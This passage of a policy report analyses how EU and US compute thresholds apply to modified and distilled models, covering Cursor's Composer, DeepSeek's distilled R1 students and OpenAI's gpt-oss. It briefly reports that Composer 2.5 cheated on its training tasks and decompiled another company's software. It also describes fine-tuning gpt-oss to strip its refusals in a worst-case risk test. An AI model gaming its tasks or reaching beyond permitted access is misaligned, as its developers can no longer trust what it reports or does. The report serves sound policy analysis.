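| Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 to 3.5 × 10^25 |
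| Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.1 to 5.0 × 10^25 |

Both totals are above 10^25 and below 10^26. The ranges assume that Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, but there is some reason to doubt this. By the standard formula, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for continued pre-training on 90 trillion tokens, or for reinforcement learning on about 68 trillion, counting the compute for both generation and training. By comparison, Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens in all to train Kimi K2.5.

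Long training sessions may explain part of the difference. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. That work is usually small but grows with the length of the text, and Cursor says some of its sessions ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor may also have measured its share in chip-hours or money. In reinforcement learning, a chip-hour can include a lot of waiting, although Cursor designed its system to generate text and update the weights at the same time. On the other hand, Cursor's newer chips, running at low numerical precision, can do more arithmetic in an hour than older ones, and the EU counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

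Only large errors would change the result. Composer 2 would fall below 10^25 only if Cursor had used less than a quarter of the compute estimated here, and below the one-third limit only if it had used about a ninth. Composer 2.5 would reach 10^26 if Cursor had used almost three times the estimate. So Composer 2 is probably above the EU threshold, Composer 2.5 almost certainly is, and both are probably below the American one.

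The total can also keep growing after release. Cursor says it trains Composer on real users' interactions and can ship an improved version several times a day. The EU guidelines treat such updates by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle, so Cursor would have to keep adding their compute to the total. It would also have to count the compute it used to create unpublished training tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. For some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it. Cursor does not say whether its 85 percent includes the compute used to make these tasks.

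### Who would report in the European Union

Under the Commission's guidelines, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2, assuming that the model is general-purpose and on the EU market. Cursor added so much compute that small questions about counting don't change this. Even if all of its training had been reinforcement learning and the count excluded generated text, the added compute would still have been 2.25 times the original model's, almost seven times the limit. Claiming that it could not estimate Moonshot's compute would not help Cursor either, because the fallback limit is far lower.

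Cursor's notification would have to cover the total compute, including Moonshot's part. Moonshot would remain the provider of Kimi K2.5 and would have no duty to assess Composer. The one-third test works well in cases like this, where further training turns an ordinary general-purpose model into one above 10^25, because it makes the company that did most of the training responsible for the resulting model.

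Cursor could object that Composer is not a general-purpose model. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained it only on code, and that it won't "help you do your taxes" and would not be able to write poems. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor and Fireworks staff argue that because a model's weights can hold only so much, devoting them to software engineering makes the model better and cheaper at that task.

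But this describes only what Cursor added. Composer 2 began with the weights of a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text and images, and further training on code may weaken its general abilities without removing them. Cursor's own data was mostly but not entirely code, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which also lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among the model's uses. Composer also generates language, and its training compute is far above the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission's example of a model too narrow to count is one that transcribes speech, and programming covers a much wider range of tasks.

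Composer is therefore probably general-purpose. Cursor would have a much stronger argument that Composer has become a narrow model if it published tests showing that Composer does badly on most ordinary tasks unrelated to software.

Cursor could also notify the Commission and argue that Composer does not match the most advanced models. This would be difficult because Cursor itself called Composer 2 "frontier-level". According to the technical report, Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Cursor could reply that these results concern only programming, but programming skill matters for some of the risks regulators worry about, such as cyberattacks. During training, Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat on its tasks, and in one case it reconstructed part of another company's software by decompiling the code. This is a good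 reason to test the model, though it does not make the model dangerous.

Cursor places Composer on the EU market if it sells its editor with the model to customers there. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as available through the editor, by subscription or at a price per token. Building a model into an app counts as placing it on the market, so Cursor does not have to publish the weights to become a provider.

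As of October 2026, Cursor, Moonshot, Fireworks and the Commission appear to have said nothing publicly about Composer's status under the AI Act. Cursor may have notified the Commission without announcing it, or it may have decided that its models are too specialized to count as general-purpose. The duties would have applied from Composer 2's release in March, although the Commission could not enforce them until August.

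### What Fireworks could know

According to the technical report, Cursor updated Composer's weights on a training cluster, while Fireworks separately ran the copies of Composer that generated attempts at the training tasks. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to shared storage, and Fireworks downloaded them and updated its copies. Cursor therefore controlled the weights and the training, which makes it the modifier under the guidelines, although Moonshot's phrase "hosted RL and inference platform" could suggest that Fireworks trained the model. In an ordinary fine-tuning service, the host updates the weights and keeps them.

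Fireworks knew which model Cursor had started from and could count the tokens its own chips generated, so it could make a fair estimate of the compute used in reinforcement learning. If Cursor trained once on every generated token, the total is four times the compute Fireworks used to generate them. According to the technical report, Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, which supports this assumption, though Cursor may have discarded some attempts.

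The continued pre-training is harder to estimate from outside because Fireworks did not have to generate anything for it. If half of Cursor's estimated 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP went to each stage, Fireworks would have performed about 2.2 × 10^24, an eighth of Cursor's training, and could have inferred another 6.5 × 10^24. It would have learned about the half spent on continued pre-training only if Cursor told it. Cursor may well have done so, since the two companies worked closely together, but another host might not be told.

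Fireworks apparently had no duty to report any of this. The EU rules place the duties on the provider, and the 2024 American proposal for cloud companies covered only foreign customers. A rule that relied on hosts might also need information from several of them, because the company that generates the text might not own the chips that update the weights. The whole training job for Composer 2 used chips in three regions, and Fireworks generated text on clusters in the United States and Europe.

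### California and the next model

Composer 2 and 2.5 are probably well below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, even with Moonshot's compute included, so the difficult question of whether a modifier must add the original developer's compute does not arise for them there. The same is true in New York and Illinois, whose laws use the same threshold. A company could therefore have to assess a model for systemic risk in Europe but not have to produce a transparency report for it in its home country.

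In May 2026, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and even the low end of the range would be three times the American threshold. California's SB 53 covers developers from the time they begin training such a model, so Cursor and SpaceXAI may already have duties under it. They probably could not count their shares of the compute separately, because the law's definition of a "person" includes groups acting in concert.

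SpaceX had also bought Cursor by August 2026, according to an OpenAI announcement that month. The purchase does not change how much compute went into the existing Composer models or who trained them, but it does affect Cursor's status under California's rules for the next model. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with the developer's own. SpaceX's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so Cursor would count as a large frontier developer even if its own sales were below it.

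## DeepSeek's distilled models and the compute that is not counted

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models made by distillation. It fine-tuned four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta on text generated by R1 and related DeepSeek models. This probably took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the base models, whereas Cursor probably used several times its base model's compute. The distilled models could still solve hard math problems, largely because of the compute DeepSeek had already used to train the models that generated the text. Most rules don't count that compute.

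### Six students and one set of examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 804,745 training examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. About 627,000 are reasoning problems, mostly in math and programming. DeepSeek used a partly trained version of R1 to generate several answers to each problem, and kept only those that were correct and readable. The other 178,000 examples cover tasks such as writing and factual questions, and come partly from data that DeepSeek had already used for V3. DeepSeek assembled the set to train R1 and then reused it to train the six distilled models, which received no reinforcement learning.

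DeepSeek trained the models on the examples two or three times. The fine-tuning compute below assumes three passes, or 12.9 billion tokens. The estimates for the base models assume 15 trillion training tokens each, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. AIME is an American math competition for high school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Pre-training of the base (FLOP) | Fine-tuning, three passes (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
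|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distill-Llama-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
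| R1 (the teacher) | 3.3 × 10^24 | – | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The fine-tuning is 0.09 percent of the base's compute in every row, because the size of the model cancels out. The share would be small even if the assumption about the bases were far off. If Alibaba had trained one of them on only 1 trillion tokens, it would be 1.3 percent.

It is harder to say how much the fine-tuning improved the models. Guo and colleagues write that the students outperform the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models, but their tables leave out those versions' scores and compare the students with other companies' models instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent on AIME, less than a third of the smallest student's score, but scored much higher than that student on GPQA Diamond. The closest baseline is Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an older relative of the base model for Distill-Qwen-7B. It scored 7.9 percent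 on AIME, while Distill-Qwen-7B scored 55.5 percent. The newer base may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

### The same base without a teacher

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason as well without a teacher model. It applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using math, programming and science problems.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
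|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Direct reinforcement learning probably also used more compute. Each step used 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens. If the average answer was a quarter of that length, 10,000 steps took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP for generation and training combined, more than four times the compute used to fine-tune the distilled version. If every answer was the maximum length, they took 17 times the fine-tuning compute.

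The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the distilled model also trained on general tasks and the two runs used different problems. But the gaps on AIME and LiveCodeBench are probably too large for these differences to explain. A regulator who looked only at the compute added to the base model would rank the two models in the wrong order.

A fair comparison of total compute would also include some of the compute used to train R1. How much to include is hard to decide, because the same teacher model can be used to train any number of student models.

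### How much compute went into the teacher

By the standard formula, pre-training V3 took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier estimate that R1's reinforcement learning added about 20 percent to this now looks much too high. That estimate assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version made by reinforcement learning alone, and used some of its answers to start R1's training. Guo and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the maximum compute used to train R1-Zero. The training had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. DeepSeek capped the answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the total would have been about 0.21 trillion tokens, which corresponds to roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 percent of the compute used for V3's pre-training.

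The chip-hours lead to a similar conclusion. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the examples took 5,000. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's model, the total is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5 percent of V3's pre-training. The true figure is probably lower because generating text usually uses chips inefficiently.

The teacher's total is therefore about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from V3's pre-training. The correction also strengthens the earlier objection to the EU's one-third test, because an outside company that had turned V3 into R1 would have used at most about a sixth of the compute needed to become a provider.

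### What the EU rules count

The European Commission's annex treats each part of this history differently. For Distill-Llama-70B, the largest student, the amounts are roughly as follows:

| Part of the training | Compute (FLOP) | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's pre-training of the base | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning | up to 5.4 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Generating the examples | 3 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | Only if the examples are not public |
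| Training V3 and R1 | 3.4 × 10^24 | No |

The lower figure for generation covers only the examples DeepSeek kept. The upper figure comes from the 5,000 chip-hours and allows for discarded attempts, which also count. For the smallest student model, even the lower figure is more than twice the fine-tuning compute.

It is unclear whether the examples are public. Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek releases them, but the paper has only "xxx" in place of the web address. Whether they are public makes no practical difference here, because generating them accounts for less than a thousandth of the total compute.

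Distill-Llama-70B has 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the teacher's compute is excluded, well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Counting the teacher's compute raises the total to about 9.8 × 10^24, so close to the threshold that a small error in the assumed number of training tokens could put the model on either side.

The effect on DeepSeek would be even larger. Its modification counts as 0.09 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third limit for all six models. If V3 and R1 were included, the modification would count as 55 percent of the original compute for Distill-Llama-70B and about 25 times the original for the smallest student, and DeepSeek would be the provider of all six models.

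The Commission doesn't explain why it leaves out the teacher's training compute, but there are good reasons to do so. A student gets only part of the teacher's ability, and the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models scored far below R1. Counting the teacher in full would attribute 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than the 2.9 × 10^24 used to train the much more capable Qwen2.5-32B. It would also require a modifier to find out the training compute of someone else's model, which is already hard for the base model and often impossible for a closed teacher.

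Because of the exclusion, the count misses the compute that improved the students. Their cumulative compute would have been almost the same if DeepSeek had written 800,000 equally good examples by hand.

### Rules that look at the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest closing this gap by covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. They are especially concerned about a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only a smaller student. They acknowledge that this loophole depends on how well regulators check for unreleased models. It is already narrower in California, where SB 53 applies to a developer once it begins training a frontier model, so the teacher would be covered, though the student still might not be.

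This rule would not have covered DeepSeek's student models, since their teacher, R1, was below both the European and the American thresholds. For a teacher above a threshold, the rule would be too broad, because a student with 1.5 billion parameters would have the same duties as the teacher even if it had learned only to imitate the teacher's style. A sensible version would need a minimum for either the student's training compute or its measured abilities.

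New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models. The 2026 amendment brought its scope close to that of California's law, which has no separate category for distilled models. If the two laws now match as closely as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison suggests, New York's law no longer covers a model because of the model it was distilled from.

The withdrawn export rule counted some teachers' compute, but only if more than 10 percent of the student's training used a teacher's unpublished data. That condition works for a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs. For DeepSeek's distilled models, the teacher's examples account for less than 0.1 percent of the training operations, so the rule would not have counted the teacher's compute. The share of training that involves a teacher is a poor guide to how much the student learns from it.

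### The tenfold credit

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose a simpler rule. If a developer uses distillation or a similar technique, its model would be treated as if it had been trained with up to ten times its actual compute. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 FLOP in the United States. The rule is more practical because the developer only has to know that it used a teacher model, not how much compute the teacher required.

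The evidence for a factor of ten comes from a mix of techniques: distillation; "kickstarting", in which a trained agent helps a new one learn the same task; and "reincarnation", in which developers reuse earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning.

| Case | Saving | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.7 times | Size, compared with the teacher |
| MiniLLM experiments | 2.5 times | Compute, compared with an undistilled model of equal performance |
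| Reincarnation, to surpass the earlier agent | 2 to 5 times | Compute |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times | Size, compared with the teacher |
| Kickstarting | 9.6 times | Training steps, compared with starting from scratch |
| Orca | 10 times | Compute, compared with ChatGPT |
| Reincarnation, to match the earlier agent | 10 to 15 times | Compute |
| MiniMA | 50 times | Compute |

These figures measure different things, and some do not measure compute. A model ten times smaller than its teacher takes ten times less compute to train only if it trains on the same number of tokens. DistilBERT and TinyBERT are also small models derived from BERT, a language model from 2018, and are very different from reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings, and they describe ten as an upper figure.

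The ratio of DeepSeek R1's training compute to that of its distilled models depends heavily on which model and which training are counted. Distill-Qwen-32B has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters, but R1 took only 1.2 times as much compute when the training of the base models is included. Distill-Llama-70B took nearly twice as much compute as R1 and scored lower. If only the training that produced the reasoning ability is counted, training R1-Zero and R1 and generating their examples took about 60 times the compute of fine-tuning Distill-Qwen-32B. The ratio therefore ranges from below 1 to about 60 for the same teacher and set of examples, so a single factor of ten has little support.

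If the credit were applied in Europe and covered a student's whole compute, the law would presume systemic risk in three students but not in R1, their more capable teacher. Distill-Qwen-14B, Distill-Qwen-32B and Distill-Llama-70B would all exceed the lowered threshold of 10^24 FLOP, while R1 would stay below the ordinary threshold of 10^25, assuming that training on its own earlier outputs did not count as reuse. If the credit covered only the fine-tuning, none of the students would be affected, because ten times 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP is still negligible.

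Pistillo and Villalobos argued that the burden would be small because fewer than 40 organizations had trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. But a developer can fine-tune an existing model without having trained one that large. At the 2024 prices quoted earlier, the computing for Distill-Qwen-32B's fine-tuning cost about $1,700. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledged that the number of developers could grow, and mentioned that a team of six built Orca. Their separate proposal for fine-tuning, which starts at 15 percent of the original compute, would exclude all of DeepSeek's distilled models. A regulator who adopted both proposals would have to decide which takes precedence.

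A credit would be easier to defend if regulators used it only to decide which models to test. They could then exempt a distilled model from further duties if it performed no better than its base on dangerous tasks.

### Students the original developer does not know about

Alibaba and Meta could easily learn that DeepSeek had used their models, because DeepSeek put "Qwen" and "Llama" in the names of the distilled models. The developer of a teacher model may have no such clue. Fine-tuning a model requires its weights, and the result usually keeps its architecture. A student model can learn from the teacher's text alone, so it may have a different architecture and share no weights with the teacher.

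Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages used to pre-train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that V3 may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. They add that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pre-training. If V3 did gain knowledge this way, OpenAI's training contributed to V3, R1 and all six distilled models. Nobody can say how much, and OpenAI could not have found out from its own records. The EU's exclusion of public synthetic data makes sense here, because DeepSeek could hardly have worked out which model wrote each page.

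Deliberate distillation from a closed model is different, because the student's developer knows where the data came from. If the developer keeps that data private, the European Commission's annex requires it to count the compute used to generate the data toward its cumulative total, even though the teacher's developer ran the chips. The student's developer may not know how many active parameters the teacher has, but a rough guess is enough. Generating 4.3 billion tokens takes 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP if the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, and less than 10^22 FLOP if it has ten times as many. Both amounts are small compared with the compute used to pre-train a large model.

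The greater difficulty is that a developer who uses a teacher model's outputs without permission has a strong reason not to disclose it. The teacher's developer can see that an account is requesting a lot of text, but not what the customer later does with it. EU rules would not normally reveal the connection either. A modifier far below the one-third limit does not have to publish a summary of the data it added. A company that trains its own model from scratch must publish one, but it need not count the teacher's training in the compute it reports.

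Requiring the teacher's developer to report such a student would make little sense, because that developer did not choose to release anything that others could train further and may not know that the student exists. Only the student's developer knows both the base model and the source of the training examples. Regulators would learn more by simply requiring the student's developer to name any model whose outputs made up a substantial part of the training data than by adjusting the compute total again. This disclosure would depend on the developer's honesty, as the compute figure already does.

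## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the duties of a developer who releases weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone train it further and cannot undo the release. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that someone modifying it might achieve. No law required this test, and a model of that size is still below every compute threshold that triggers safety duties.

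### What changes when the weights are public

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this for copies of the weights that others hold. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals or to cause harm, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI would not normally learn of the fine-tuning either.

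A modification far too small to reach any compute threshold can still change what a model will do. In May 2026, altered versions of open models from Meta and Google answered dangerous requests in tests by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the original report.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem, because people who planned to misuse a model would not report anyway. The original developer can prevent such misuse only before it publishes the weights.

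### How OpenAI tested the model

gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active. OpenAI reports that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's own model, this is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed only 7.6 × 10^24.

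Developers of open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that a determined attacker will modify that version. The researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and used further reinforcement learning to produce specialized versions for biology and for hacking. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers', and did not release the modified models.

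The researchers asked whether these versions were dangerous in themselves and whether they were more dangerous than the open models people could already download. For the first question, they compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the second, they compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

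### The results in biology

Fine-tuning improved the model's scores substantially on many biology benchmarks, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The final version compared with the others as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Against o3 | Against other open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus |
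| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | About equal to all three | Above |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better than all three | Below |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. In a broader assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3.

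OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High. Wallace and colleagues thought that releasing it might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models, but would not advance them significantly. The team did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison understates their worst-case capabilities and is cautious in that respect.

But the conclusion also depended on timing. When SecureBio made its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared partway through OpenAI's tests and narrowed the gap. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each developer compares its model only with the latest open release, a series of small and apparently harmless steps can lead to a dangerous model. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

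### The results in cybersecurity

Extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or system to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, a difference within the margin of error. It scored 3 points lower than o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without help.

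The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training away refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker with plenty of computing power might make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

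This result may not hold for newer models. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A base model without gpt-oss's general weaknesses could gain much more from the same training.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. The changes included more training data on finding errors in lab procedures and a new benchmark with procedures not available online.

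The review was limited, according to METR (2025). OpenAI considered only recommendations about testing that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, but says the removal did not change its conclusions.

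METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a High rating. o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests how well a model can find errors in lab procedures, so a High rating seemed to depend heavily on that skill. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3 but cannot check whether OpenAI set the High threshold appropriately.

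### Modifiers the test did not cover

The assumed attacker had a large budget for a model of this size. At the 2024 prices quoted earlier, a third of gpt-oss's training compute would cost about $530,000, so an attacker who spent $1 million on training would pass the EU's one-third limit and in principle become a provider. The whole original run would have cost about $1.6 million at those prices, which suggests that a lack of expertise and data, more than a lack of money, would stop such an attacker from building the model from scratch. OpenAI deferred estimating what an attack would actually cost.

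But OpenAI's test did not cover much larger modifications. Its assumptions excluded METR's example of a biology startup that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights. Such a company could make the model more dangerous without intending to. The training that Cursor is estimated to have added to Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $12 million at the same prices, more than OpenAI's test budget. A developer's test before release is therefore most informative about small and medium modifications, which compute thresholds miss. It cannot replace a new assessment when someone else does several times as much training as the original developer did.

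The researchers also name some technical limits. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, they used simple tools, and they did not try long additional pre-training on the biological text that OpenAI had removed. Most of their benchmarks substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

OpenAI tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological text from its pre-training data and halving the use of several biology datasets. To test whether the halving helped, Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction, to stop refusing. The two models then performed similarly in biology, so the halving had no substantial effect.

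In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success with stricter filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A milder version used a small model to recheck some of the flagged documents and took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about topics related to biological threats and performed as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated ones.

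O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas other researchers had needed at most several hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards, which were added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because honest modifiers can otherwise undo a safeguard by accident.

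However, the attack used only 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training, and a modifier would need about 600 times as many to reach the EU's threshold of one third. The experiment does not show whether filtering would withstand training between those amounts.

Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information along with the question, or if the model can find it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, quoted by The Irish Times, also warns that a model without dangerous knowledge might not recognize malicious use.

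If strict filtering also works for larger models, compute thresholds will become somewhat more useful, because restoring a dangerous ability will take more training. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

### The European exemption for open models

Developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source license are exempt from the AI Act's documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

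To qualify, the license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids commercial use or restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. The developer also cannot charge for the model. The guidelines allow reasonable safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public, but a developer can hardly enforce these against people it cannot identify.

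OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 license, which meets these conditions. The model probably qualifies unless the usage policy restricts use too much. The EU duties had begun to apply three days before the release, so OpenAI's remaining duties were probably the copyright policy and the data summary, neither of which concerns what a modifier might do.

A developer loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk. If company A had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^24, it would have had to assess and reduce the model's risks even if it released the weights. The exemption is reasonable for ordinary models because publishing the weights and architecture already tells other developers a lot. Publishing a dangerous model makes its risks harder to control, so there is no good reason to reduce the developer's safety duties.

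### What the code of practice says about modification

Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, a provider of a systemic-risk model should test it with techniques, such as fine-tuning, that are at least as strong as those available to the people likely to misuse it. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss, but a provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it by law, and must find another adequate method if it does not follow the code.

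The code also expects safeguards to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider releases the model. This is difficult to achieve with open weights. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. The more sensible reading of the code is that a provider whose safeguards will not last must show that the model is acceptably safe without them, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss. A strict reading would prevent anyone from releasing the weights of a systemic-risk model until safeguards improved.

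The code requires the provider to protect the weights against theft only until they are public, after which protection makes no sense. A model less capable than one already available for download needs no such protection. The provider must still track serious incidents after release, and the code suggests making it easy for modifiers and users to report them. The provider cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, so it will depend heavily on these reports.

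### The case for open release

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models that Biden's 2023 order had requested. The agency recommended against immediate restrictions because the evidence did not show that they were necessary, but it did not rule out future ones. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The agency focused on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. That comparison has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues describe, which is that the baseline rises with every release.

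The debate resumed in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and some American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter defending open weights, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Fireworks, which hosted Composer's reinforcement learning.

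Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Its signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they believe openness can improve safety, because many researchers can look for flaws and because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

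In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, competition and control, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. This is also a problem for a policy based on demonstrated harms, since nobody can withdraw the weights after the first harm. The signatories' argument is stronger for software flaws, which defenders can often fix quickly.

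### The case for stronger duties before release

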